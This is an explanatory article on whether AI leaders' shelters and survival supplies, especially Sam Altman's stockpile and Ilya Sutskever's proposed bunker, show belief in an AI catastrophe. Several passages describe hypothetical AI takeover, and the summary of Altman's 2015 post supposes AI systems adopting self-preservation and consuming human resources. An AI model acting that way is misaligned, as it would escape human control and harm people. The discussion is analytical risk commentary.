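# Bunkers and survival preparations of technology leaders, and what they show about belief in an AI catastrophe

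## What a private shelter can and cannot show about a belief

Several people who build, run or fund companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have stored emergency supplies, bought remote land, built underground rooms, or talked about doing so. Journalists have covered these preparations since at least 2016, and many readers infer from them that the people who know AI best must expect a catastrophe. Skinner (2025), a commentator writing on his own blog, comes close to arguing this when he says that the founders of the big technology companies understand where technology is heading better than almost anyone and seem deeply afraid. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, goes further and presents the properties, passports and firearms as how AI billionaires will survive the consequences of their own work.

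The best-known examples are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, who in 2016 described his emergency supplies and his land in Big Sur, California; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who reportedly proposed a bunker for its researchers; Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who has an underground shelter on the Hawaiian island of Kauai; and the investor Peter Thiel, who has citizenship and land in New Zealand. Reports about employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in 2026. Their private beliefs matter to everyone else because these people help decide how quickly and carefully the technology advances.

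Public interest in the question jumped in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He claimed in a post on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post had more than 115 million views by September 9. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people asking why an industry would rush to build something it thinks could destroy them.

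Leaders' warnings about AI are hard to interpret on their own, because they can help a company. If AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, perhaps only a few firms can build it safely, and Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) calls that an effective fundraising message. Vince Lynch, who runs the Californian firm IV.AI, made a similar complaint in the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, calling declarations about human-level AI "great marketing". Private spending looks more trustworthy, because a food store that is meant to be secret does not attract investors.

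People in AI have expressed this fear publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended), publicly agreed with Coxon, Fortune (2026) reported. In 2023 most of the major figures in AI signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" (quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*). Outsiders can't tell from such statements how likely the signatories think a disaster is. Coxon's word was "could". People who infer belief from bunkers read that as "will", or at least "probably will", and the preparations would have to be evidence for that stronger belief.

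### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. The BBC describes it as the point at which machines match human intelligence, while Harrison Dupré describes a system generally more intelligent than humans, which is a higher bar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has all the tools of a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. When somebody ties a plan to the arrival of AGI, as Sutskever did, two listeners may therefore picture events that are years apart.

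An AI takeover is a scenario in which an AI system that people can no longer control acts against them. People often use "AI catastrophe" to mean something else. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026), a briefing for executives, uses the phrase for a widespread cyberattack or an engineered virus that a bad actor sets loose, and assumes that something of the kind will hit within 18 months. In both cases, a person uses AI to cause harm, and the AI system is still under human control.

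A catastrophe kills very many people or breaks down society but leaves survivors, while extinction leaves none. A person who builds a shelter sees at least some chance of a disaster with survivors, because someone certain of extinction would have little reason to build one.

Upheaval around AI is harm that people cause in response to AI: a war over the technology, its seizure by a state, or unrest over lost jobs.

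Prepping means storing supplies, learning skills or securing a refuge in case normal services or public order fail. It ranges from keeping a cupboard of tinned food to building a billionaire's compound. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports prices of $2,000 to $20,000 to join a ranch where members can wait out a disaster, $55,000 for a place in a luxury bunker in South Dakota, and $10 million to $100 million for a private bunker fitted out by the Swiss firm Oppidum.

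"Shelter" is the neutral word for any protected room or structure. "Bunker" suggests a hardened one, but people also use it loosely. In an interview with Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal*, Coxon complained that AI research happens on laptops in San Francisco rather than in "a bunker in the desert", by which he meant a secure workplace like the one the Manhattan Project had.

### Four explanations

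A person in the AI industry might have a shelter because they fear AI itself, fear upheaval around AI, prepare for disasters in general, or have ordinary motives such as privacy, personal security and taste in property. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same person, and even to the same building.

The popular inference is that owners buy shelters because they fear AI itself. This fear covers direct harm from the technology, whether a system escapes human control or an attacker uses it as a weapon. If it drove a purchase, the purchase should come after the owner grew more alarmed about AI, and ideally the owner would have mentioned AI as a reason.

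With upheaval, AI causes the trouble but people do the damage. Sutskever's proposal seems to belong here. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that he reasoned governments around the world would want AGI badly enough to put its makers in danger. AI executives have also started to worry about the public. In early 2026, several told Axios privately that a "ban AI" movement might form before the 2028 election. Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) quotes a later Axios report that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for a popular and political revolt after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. That scenario fits two explanations, since the attack is harm from AI and the revolt is a response to it.

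Visible anger over AI has been modest so far. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported a crowd of around a hundred outside Anthropic's offices on the rainy November day when the company went public. Still, an executive could reasonably want a refuge from angry people without believing that AI will turn on its makers. A shelter built for that reason would show that its owner expects AI to be important and resented.

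General disaster preparation is meant for many possible disasters, with no single one as the main reason. War, pandemics, earthquakes and a failed power grid all call for roughly the same water, food, medicine and distance from cities. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, has called the wealthy version "apocalypse insurance". An AI developer who prepares this way may well count AI among the dangers, but might have bought the same things even if they didn't.

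People can have ordinary reasons for building a shelter that have nothing to do with a disaster. Rich people like large houses, which often have basements. The BBC notes that Zuckerberg's building permits in Palo Alto refer to basements, though some of his neighbours use the word "bunker". Famous people also attract stalkers and burglars, and AI companies have everyday security problems. In August 2026, Anthropic told employees to work from home because its security contractors might go on strike, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*, which mentions emerging threats to workers as one reason guards matter to such firms. A strong door and a guarded fence are reasonable purchases for someone in that position, whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

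Even the owner may find it difficult to separate these motives. Hoffman told the *New Yorker* that "human motivation is complex" and that people may simply want "a safety blanket for this thing that scares me" (quoted in Tyla, 2025). The fear can be vague, or change from year to year, while the shelter stays the same.

### How much an act reveals

How much a colleague's umbrella reveals about whether rain is forecast depends on her habits. If she brings an umbrella to work on nine in ten days when rain is forecast, and on only one in ten other days, seeing her with it is good evidence that rain is forecast. If she carries one every day, it is no evidence of the forecast, even if it is large and expensive.

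The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an act indicates that a person holds a certain belief. It is the probability of the act if the person holds the belief, divided by the probability of the same act if the person does not. The ratio is 9 for the selective colleague and 1 for the one who always carries an umbrella. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the person holds the belief, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 should leave an observer's opinion unchanged. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio, so two people who start far apart can agree on the ratio and still disagree afterwards.

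A shelter is evidence that its owner fears an AI disaster only if people with that fear are more likely to build one than similar people without it. Arguments from bunkers usually focus on the first group. A wealthy person who feared an AI disaster might well build a shelter, but so might one who was preparing for disasters in general or had ordinary motives. The natural way to estimate how often people build shelters without that fear is to study people of similar wealth or outlook who do not work on AI. If they buy remote land about as often as AI executives do, the purchases are weak evidence of what the executives believe about AI.

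A private shelter is weak evidence of how likely its owner thinks an AI catastrophe is. Many people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%, even though they don't expect rain, because carrying one is easy and getting soaked is unpleasant. A shelter can serve the same purpose against a tail risk, which is an unlikely event with very large consequences. Axios reports that AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes much higher. Someone who puts them at 10% thinks things will probably go well but still has a decent reason to prepare, as does someone who puts them at 80%. A shelter may help distinguish both of them from someone who thinks the whole idea is absurd.

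### Facts to look for

The ratio in a particular case depends mostly on a few details, and news stories often leave some of them out.

The first thing to establish is what the person built or bought. Buying land, stocking a cupboard and building an underground room with its own power supply are very different acts, and all of them differ from a remark in a meeting, which costs nothing. Specific features can also help show which disaster the person had in mind. A gas mask is useful only in some disasters, whereas a house in a pretty valley is consistent with almost any explanation.

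A shelter's construction date can rule out some explanations for it. Zuckerberg reportedly began work on his Kauai estate as early as 2014, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so alarm about modern chatbots cannot have been his original reason for the project, though it could have influenced later additions.

A bunker's cost should be judged relative to its owner's wealth. A $10 million bunker takes 0.1% of a $10 billion fortune, the same share as $100 for a household with $100,000. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He may have given up a larger share of his wealth than any billionaire has spent on a bunker, and he named AI as the reason.

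The stated purpose therefore matters too, in the owner's own words where possible. A reason the owner gave at the time is better evidence than one a journalist supplied years later. Denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone with a real refuge has good reason to keep it secret. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether he was creating a doomsday bunker, he said "no" and compared the space to a basement, an answer an owner would give whether or not the space was a bunker.

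Finally, it matters who reported the story and how many times it was retold. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) states in its headline that tech workers are buying bunkers, but the article mentions only people looking for remote land, and no completed purchase by any of them. Hoffman's estimate of how common "apocalypse insurance" is has also changed as others repeated it. In the BBC's version, about half of the super-wealthy have it, and New Zealand is a popular place for their homes. Tyla narrows the group to super-wealthy tech entrepreneurs and describes the homes as "nuclear-hardened" silos. Skinner writes that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires are building bunkers. All three versions go back to Hoffman's guess about his acquaintances, but a reader who found them separately could easily count them as three pieces of evidence.

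## Sam Altman's supplies and land in Big Sur

Sam Altman's reputation as a prepper comes mostly from a few sentences he said to startup founders in 2016, which Tad Friend reported in a profile in the 10 October issue of the *New Yorker*. Altman was 31. Since 2014 he had run Y Combinator, an accelerator whose programme has batches of young companies compete for investors' money, and he also led OpenAI with Elon Musk. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than a year old, and it released ChatGPT six years later.

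The stockpile was a small part of the profile. The profile filled 13 magazine pages and was titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online (Lashinsky, 2016). Lashinsky's summary of it, in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, highlighted Altman's fight against destructive AI and his wish to pay everyone a stipend once robots do the work, but didn't mention the survival gear.

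### The 2016 remark

Altman told the founders of a startup called Shypmate about his hobbies. He had five racing cars, including two McLarens, and liked flying rented planes around California. He also had "one odd one", prepping for survival. The founders looked bewildered, so he gave an explanation, which SFist (2016) reprinted.

Altman said that when his friends get drunk, they talk about how the world will end. He described an engineered virus first and in the most detail. In 2011 a Dutch laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus to make it far more contagious, and Altman said that the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus in the next twenty years had become "well, nonzero". He said the "other most popular scenarios" were AI that attacks us and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources.

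"Popular" presumably meant popular among his friends. Altman described the virus's history and gave a time frame, but he mentioned AI only briefly and didn't estimate how likely that scenario was. He didn't say that AI worried him more than the other two scenarios, or that he had bought anything because of it. Still, AI was part of his answer to the question of why he prepped.

Altman told the founders that he tried not to think about it too much, but that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and gas masks from the Israeli army. He also had "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". Big Sur is a mountainous, thinly populated stretch of coast south of San Francisco, and Altman's hobby of flying gave him a way to get there in an emergency.

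Friend also wrote that Altman's backup plan "if the pandemic does come" was to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. Later writers have often dropped details about which disasters Altman was preparing for. Futurism gave the virus and AI as his examples but left out nuclear war, and Harrison Dupré connected the whole stockpile to an AI disaster.

### What each item is good for

Potassium iodide has the narrowest use of anything on the list. It fills the thyroid gland with ordinary iodine, so the gland absorbs less of the radioactive iodine that nuclear explosions and reactor accidents release. It doesn't help in a pandemic or against a hostile AI. Anyone who stores it for a disaster is preparing for radiation, which matches Altman's third scenario.

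The gas masks are the supplies best suited to a virus, because a tight mask with a suitable filter keeps out airborne germs. They would also protect against poison gas, which is why Israel issued masks to its civilians before the Gulf War of 1991. The antibiotics would not kill a virus, but they can treat the bacterial pneumonia that sometimes follows flu, and they would be valuable for infected wounds if pharmacies had closed.

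Guns and gold are for a breakdown of public order, when the police don't come and banks or currencies have failed. Any of the three scenarios Altman described could lead to that. Batteries and water are useful in almost every emergency, including an earthquake in California, which is much more likely than any of the three. Land in Big Sur would put him far from crowds during an epidemic and far from the cities an enemy might bomb.

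Nothing on the list is specific to AI, and Altman could have ended up with exactly the same supplies if he had never thought about it. Some of them would help if an AI system attacked the power grid and left most people alive, but a household would want the same batteries and water after an earthquake. He would have had little reason to own potassium iodide without the threat of nuclear war, and the gas masks would be harder to explain without the virus.

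### The email to Business Insider

Business Insider covered the profile that month, and Altman answered its questions by email. He wrote that people have "different pet theories" and that most of his friends don't think the world is going to end. He said they believe that technology makes the world more volatile, and that there is "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". Altman was describing his friends' views, though he gave no sign of disagreeing with them, and articles sometimes treat the remark as his own estimate of the risk.

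Altman confirmed that he owned the supplies but played them down. He wrote that Big Sur was his favourite place in the world anyway, and that he had the gear for fun because it "just appeals to little boy survival fantasies". He added, "I don't expect to ever use it."

One obvious reason to discount the email is that Altman had a strong incentive to make his prepping sound like a joke. A national magazine had just shown him, the head of a respected investment programme, talking about guns and gas masks to people half expecting career advice. But the email is consistent with how he first raised the subject. He had listed prepping among his hobbies, along with the McLarens, before there was any publicity to manage.

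The two accounts differ in tone. Altman's remark that he tries not to think about the end of the world suggests that his preparations were not purely for fun. Both accounts are probably partly true, since collecting survival gear can be enjoyable and also calm a real worry. The gear was cheap for Altman, so even a tiny risk and a little enjoyment would have been reason enough to buy it, and he could do so without deciding which mattered more.

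Altman is the only source for all of this. He had no obvious reason to invent the supplies, and he confirmed them in writing, so it is reasonable to accept that they existed. It is unclear how much he had, when he bought the supplies, and whether he has maintained them since 2016.

### What he had already written about AI

Altman has written publicly about his worry about AI, so it doesn't have to be inferred from his gas masks. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his blog, Altman (2015) called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He published it before he helped found OpenAI, so he was not yet promoting an AI company of his own.

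Developers usually give a program something to optimise, which Altman called a "fitness function". As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often satisfy it in ways nobody predicted. He argued that a very capable system pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people need, and might wipe people out in the process, through indifference rather than malice. He compared this to how we wash our hands without ill will towards the bacteria, because we don't want them in the way.

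He also thought self-preservation would be a useful subgoal for many AI systems, whatever goals their developers gave them. He thought progress might look slow and then speed up sharply once software could improve itself, which could leave people little time to react.

He was much less sure when this would happen. He wrote that most people in the field felt it was many years away, and that it was hard to have a strong view on whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such a system would be very dangerous but dismiss it as impossible or distant.

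A comparison in the post helps explain the stockpile. Altman thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen than a machine disaster. He still ranked superhuman machine intelligence first because it could kill every human, which the virus was unlikely to do. He wrote that surviving the arrival of such a system "may not be possible".

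A person with those beliefs would sensibly buy supplies for the virus. The value of a stockpile against any one disaster is roughly the probability of that disaster, multiplied by how much the supplies improve the owner's chance of surviving it. The total value is the sum over all the disasters:

$$V = \sum_i p_i\,(s_i - u_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of disaster $i$, $s_i$ is the chance of surviving it with supplies, and $u_i$ is the chance without them.

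Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of a terrible virus and that supplies raise the owner's chance of surviving it from 60% to 80%. The stockpile then adds 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points, to the owner's overall chance of survival. That is a decent return on the price of some masks and antibiotics. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone, with or without supplies. That risk adds nothing to the value of the stockpile, and would still add nothing if it were 60%.

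If Altman meant what he wrote in 2015, his supplies are almost no evidence of how likely he thought it was that AI would cause human extinction. Supplies could help in a milder AI attack that left survivors, and "AI that attacks us" is vague enough to include one, but in the 2015 post he was worried about AI killing everyone.

### An anxious temperament

The *New Yorker* profile also contains some evidence that Altman worries in general. His mother told Friend that he keeps "an awful lot tied up inside". He would look up a headache on Google and then call her, and she would have to reassure him that it was stress, not meningitis or lymphoma. She called this "cyber-chondria", meaning health anxiety fed by searching the internet.

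This makes Altman's supplies weaker evidence that he believes in an AI catastrophe, because an anxious person might well store medicine and water without any fear of AI. It may also be relevant that his mother's examples were both illnesses, and that the disaster he described in most detail to the founders was a disease.

A parent's affectionate complaint about headaches is weak evidence of how someone plans for a nuclear war, and many people who search for their symptoms don't prepare for disasters. Anxiety can also make a person more afraid of many things, including AI.

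Altman later showed signs of strain that do concern AI. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in an interview that he hadn't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched (Roytburg, 2025). Running such a controversial company would keep many people awake, so poor sleep doesn't show that he expects a catastrophe, but it does make it hard to believe that he is relaxed about what he is building.

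### The 2023 and 2025 interviews

In October 2023, at the *Wall Street Journal*'s Tech Live conference, the journalist Joanna Stern asked Altman whether he was so concerned about AI that he had prepared a bunker. "I would say no," he answered, according to Business Insider. He said he had "like structures, but I wouldn't say a bunker", and did not explain what the structures were. His representatives did not reply when the publication asked for comment.

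He finished by calling the question ridiculous, because "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong".

Business Insider treated Altman's reply as a joke about billionaires' bunkers, and the tone may well have been light. But he had made the same point eight years earlier, when he wrote that people might not be able to survive a superhuman system at all. Stern assumed in her question that a person who feared AI enough would want a bunker. Altman rejected that assumption, but he did not say that he was unafraid. Earlier that year he had endorsed the public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and had warned in a co-written OpenAI post that AI could outperform people in most areas within a decade and could pose an existential threat.

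It is less clear what he meant by AGI. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), the interviewer suggested that it is AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work. Altman agreed, but said that people get too hung up on exact definitions. AGI in that sense could "go wrong" in milder ways than extinction, such as mass unemployment and riots, and stored food would be some help then. His 2023 answer makes most sense if he had the worst case in mind.

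Altman described his property more fully to the comedian Theo Von in July 2025, in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). Von said that a lot of technology leaders have bunkers, mentioned Zuckerberg's in Hawaii, and asked whether Altman had one. Altman said he had underground basements of heavy, reinforced concrete but nothing he would call a bunker, and Von replied that he would call that a bunker.

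Altman asked what the difference was. Von answered that a bunker is somewhere to hide "when it all goes off", and Altman said he had been thinking that he should "really do a good version of one of those". He said this was "not because of AI" but because "people are dropping bombs in the world again". Someone in the room read out definitions of the two words, including that a bunker is built to withstand explosions. A voice that appears to be Altman's replied, "We don't have that yet."

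Whether or not they count as a bunker, Altman's several heavily reinforced concrete rooms underground are more than most homes have, and they would be useful to someone hiding from a bomb or an intruder. He evidently wasn't satisfied with their protection against explosions, since he wanted a better version. The "structures" of 2023 may be the same rooms. He hasn't said where they are or when they were built, so there is no way to tell whether they followed some new alarm about AI.

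His stated reason is plausible. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran the month before the episode came out, and Russia was still bombing Ukraine. The reason also fits what he said nine years earlier, when he named nuclear war as one of his three scenarios and had potassium iodide on his list.

Altman's denial deserves less weight because the head of OpenAI would be unlikely to tell a popular podcast that he wanted a bunker because of his own product. But he had already said publicly, several times, that AI might threaten human existence, so admitting that motive would have added little. The denial is also what we would expect if he believes that no shelter helps when AGI goes wrong.

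### What he said in 2026

Altman spoke repeatedly about the danger of AI in 2026, but he does not seem to have mentioned bunkers again. In June, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his old quip that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with some great companies along the way. Six weeks later, Altman said that AI probably won't kill everyone, but he did not rule it out and declined to give a probability, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

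Altman was no more specific in September, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put the question on front pages. Asked whether there was a 10% chance of extinction from AI, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) reported estimates of the probability of doom from other leaders: 10% to 20% from Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei. Altman told her that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop development.

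The supplies Altman listed in 2016 are consistent with either a low or a high estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, so people can't use them to infer the probability he has refused to give.

In the September conversation with Fortune, Altman also answered a question about how he felt about the future of AI. He said that he had had "years—almost a decade—to get ready for this", and went on to talk about people having had time to get used to the idea. Out of context, the quote could sound like a reference to Big Sur.

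### Which explanation fits

General disaster preparation best explains what Altman has done. In 2016 he named an engineered virus and nuclear war alongside AI, and his supplies would be useful in either of those two disasters or in a breakdown of order. In 2025 he again wanted protection from bombs. The email describes the same attitude, a small allowance for things going badly wrong in a volatile world. There is little sign that his reasons changed as AI became more capable. If fear of AI had driven his stockpiling, the stockpile should have grown or changed in character during that time.

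Ordinary motives also explain a good deal, especially the land. Big Sur is beautiful, Altman says it is his favourite place, and he could afford it. He told Von that he expects to be "retired on my ranch" one day, watching the plants grow. These motives are a weaker explanation for the gas masks and potassium iodide, but his remark about boyhood fantasies suggests another. He spends money on racing cars, and he might also buy survival gear because he likes owning it.

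Altman certainly feared AI. He wrote about that fear at length in 2015, and a year later he included AI among his reasons for prepping. But his writing is much better evidence of the fear than his guns, gold and other supplies, which add little. He has also said directly that the supplies would not help in the case that frightens him most.

Fear of upheaval around AI is the explanation with the least support for the period before 2026. The war Altman imagined in 2016 was over scarce resources. He didn't connect it to a race for AI, and he didn't mention angry crowds or a government seizing OpenAI. This explanation may now be gaining support. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly attacked Altman's San Francisco house with a petrol bomb at night and threatened to set fire to an OpenAI office. Fortune linked the incident to a violent backlash against AI. The attack came too late to explain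 the reinforced basements Altman described in 2025. But if he later builds the "good version" he mentioned to Von, wanting to protect his family from people who hate his company would be enough to explain it.

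## Ilya Sutskever's proposed bunker for OpenAI's scientists

Ilya Sutskever tied his proposed bunker directly to the arrival of AGI, whereas the supplies Altman has stored have no special connection to AI. Nobody is known to have built the bunker. The proposal became public in May 2025, when *The Atlantic* published an excerpt from *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, who had interviewed more than 90 current and former employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the relevant passages at length.

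Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He studied under Geoffrey Hinton, and Hetzner and Ivanova describe him as one of the three people behind AlexNet, the 2012 program often called the Big Bang of modern AI. His colleagues therefore have good reason to listen to his predictions about what AGI will lead to.

### The exchange in 2023

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever laid out a plan to a group of new researchers. He began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He added that going into it would, of course, be optional.

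When he was interrupted, Sutskever may have been about to explain what the scientists would do inside the bunker, such as carry on working or wait for a crisis to pass. Hao doesn't report that he ever finished the sentence.

The quote comes from an unnamed researcher who attended the meeting. Hao's book came out about two years later, so the exact wording may be slightly off. Two other sources told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, which is good evidence that he talked about the idea more than once, but Hao doesn't say that either source attended this meeting.

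Hao explains the reason for the bunker in her own words, writing that governments around the world would badly want AGI and that the main scientists behind it would need protection. This seems to be a summary of what Sutskever told the group, though it could be how her sources explained his thinking to her. Hetzner and Ivanova attribute the reasoning directly to Sutskever, which is probably right but slightly more definite than Hao's text.

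The same researcher told Hao that a group of people, including Sutskever, believe that "building AGI will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture." This is a colleague's opinion of what Sutskever believed, and the excerpt never quotes Sutskever using the word "rapture".

Everything the public knows about Sutskever's proposed bunker is secondhand, and he has since given a good reason to be careful with such evidence. In October 2025, lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI questioned him under oath about complaints he had made against Altman, many of which he had taken from a colleague without checking. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he has learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge is an invitation to investigate further.

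### Why AGI's makers might need protection from states

Hao gives the reasoning in two sentences, but the rest is easy to infer. It starts from the assumption that AGI would give whoever controls it an enormous military and economic advantage. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, Hao says that OpenAI defined the quest for beneficial AGI as winner-take-all. A government that saw the race the same way would badly want to win it, or at least stop a rival from winning.

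The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman went through three proposals with his employees that the industry has discussed for developing AI safely, and that in one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. A state that thought a foreign company was about to do this would have a strong reason to act first.

Stealing the finished model might not be enough for such a state, because it would still need people who know how to train the next one. In 2023 few people knew how, and many of them worked at OpenAI. A foreign government could try to recruit, threaten or kidnap them, or kill them to slow a rival. The American government could also take over the company and direct its scientists' work.

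States have done most of these things to nuclear scientists. In 1945 the Allies captured leading German physicists, held ten of them in an English country house and secretly recorded their conversations. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in its strikes of June 2025. The United States put many of its own atomic scientists behind fences at Los Alamos, New Mexico. If governments came to see AGI as a comparable weapon, its makers would be right to worry about their safety.

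Even if the threat is real, a bunker would be poor protection. A private company can't hold out for long against a determined state. The government on whose land the bunker stood could cut off its power, send police with a warrant, or wait until the food ran out. Gathering all the scientists in one place might also make them easier for a foreign enemy to target. The danger would also begin when other governments learned that AGI was close, possibly well before its release.

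Scientists who were seriously afraid of a foreign power would normally ask their own government for protection, though they might then have to give it a say over the technology. A private bunker could stop a small team of kidnappers, and it would make more sense if the scientists wanted to avoid giving the government that say or needed somewhere safe for a few chaotic days.

Governments have mostly shown their interest in AI companies in milder ways than kidnapping staff, and officials who supervise a company have less need to do that. The Information reports that the Trump administration is setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

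### Why the bunker was not meant for an AI takeover

The people who threaten the scientists in this scenario want AGI because they expect to be able to use it. They couldn't use it in an AI takeover, and it would be strange for them to compete for its creators while it was attacking them.

A bunker would probably be useless in an AI takeover. Altman said much the same a few months after Sutskever's meeting, and Sutskever was in at least as good a position to see the problem.

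Sutskever also assumed that OpenAI would release AGI. Someone who expected the release to kill everyone would want to prevent it, and would have little use for a bunker. His remark makes more sense if he thought OpenAI would be able to control the system it released, and that the most urgent threat to its scientists would then be other people. He may have had other dangers in mind, but governments are the only one Hao's account gives as a reason for the bunker.

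Sutskever's reason was nevertheless specific to AI. He proposed the bunker because of what OpenAI was building and wanted it built before AGI was released, though it might also be useful in a pandemic or an earthquake.

### How seriously he meant it

The simplest reading is that Sutskever had a plan and intended to carry it out. He said "definitely", gave a deadline, and had a reason that makes some sense. He also raised the subject repeatedly, which people seldom do with an idea they don't care about. But no source describes a site, a budget or a person in charge, which a plan for a building usually has. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and could have asked for money to start work.

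Sutskever may have been joking. Assuring new colleagues that they won't be forced into the bunker is funny, especially if said with a straight face. His repeating the remark doesn't rule this out, since people repeat jokes too. The main evidence against it is that the researcher who was there apparently took the remark as part of a sincere belief about AGI, though newcomers sometimes miss their boss's sense of humour.

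Sutskever may instead have mentioned the bunker to build team spirit. He was talking to people who had just joined, and "once we all get into the bunker" implied that they now belonged to a small group doing something of historic importance. He liked theatrical gestures. He was known at OpenAI for leading chants of "Feel the AGI", and at a company retreat he once burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with bad intentions. A leader who does that might well talk about a bunker without having thought much about building one. This reading explains the absence of practical steps better than the literal one does, but it doesn't explain why he gave such a specific reason for the bunker.

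Hao herself emphasises belief. She told Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI* that "quasi-religious movements" have developed within Silicon Valley. On the Analyse podcast's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, she stressed that insiders sincerely believe they are on the way to creating "something akin to an AI god", with cataclysmic effects on civilisation. She has interviewed many of these people, so her impression that they are sincere deserves some weight. But it is an impression of a whole group, so it is weak evidence of why one member wanted a bunker.

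The word "rapture" fits the bunker badly. In the Christian teaching it comes from, popular among American evangelicals, God takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else to face troubles on Earth. Believers look forward to this and have no reason to hide from it. The researcher may have said "literally" only for emphasis, and may have meant that Sutskever expected AGI to transform the world suddenly and for the better, at least for some people. Hao writes that colleagues saw Sutskever as both a "boomer" and a "doomer", more excited and more afraid than ever before.

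The truth is probably a mixture of these readings. Sutskever seems to have believed that governments would want AGI badly enough to endanger its makers, and to have enjoyed the drama of saying so. He could have been serious about the danger without having decided to build a bunker, which was probably a half-formed idea.

### What he said and did about AI risk in 2023

Sutskever was open that year about his fear of AI itself. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In July he and his colleague Jan Leike launched OpenAI's Superalignment team, and the company promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The Marketing AI Institute describes the team's goal as keeping humans in control once AI can outsmart them at every cognitive task. Its article also quotes Sutskever's prediction that AI's effects will be "monumental, earth-shattering", with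 "a before and an after". In November, Mollman (2023) asked in the headline of *Who is Ilya Sutskever* why Sutskever was so worried about a superintelligence going rogue.

According to Hao, Sutskever had come to think that AGI was imminent, and he was spending half his time on safety after years of working mostly on making AI more capable. So he was addressing the danger of a rogue system through research on how to control it, and the bunker, at least as Hao describes it, was meant for a different problem.

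In May 2023 Sutskever also published a post with Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on how the world might govern superintelligence. They proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. They also suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that would absorb many existing efforts. Someone who had just written this would naturally wonder what might happen to OpenAI's scientists if governments competed for AGI instead.

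According to Hao, Sutskever began talking about a bunker more regularly around the middle of 2023, when he was also starting to doubt that OpenAI could reach AGI or handle the responsibility under its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told three board members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", a phrase people usually use about nuclear weapons. In November he and other directors fired Altman, who returned within days.

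### No known bunker, and no public explanation

No report identifies a site, a purchase or a construction contract for the bunker. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. There is no sign that he pursued the idea there or that anyone at OpenAI continued it.

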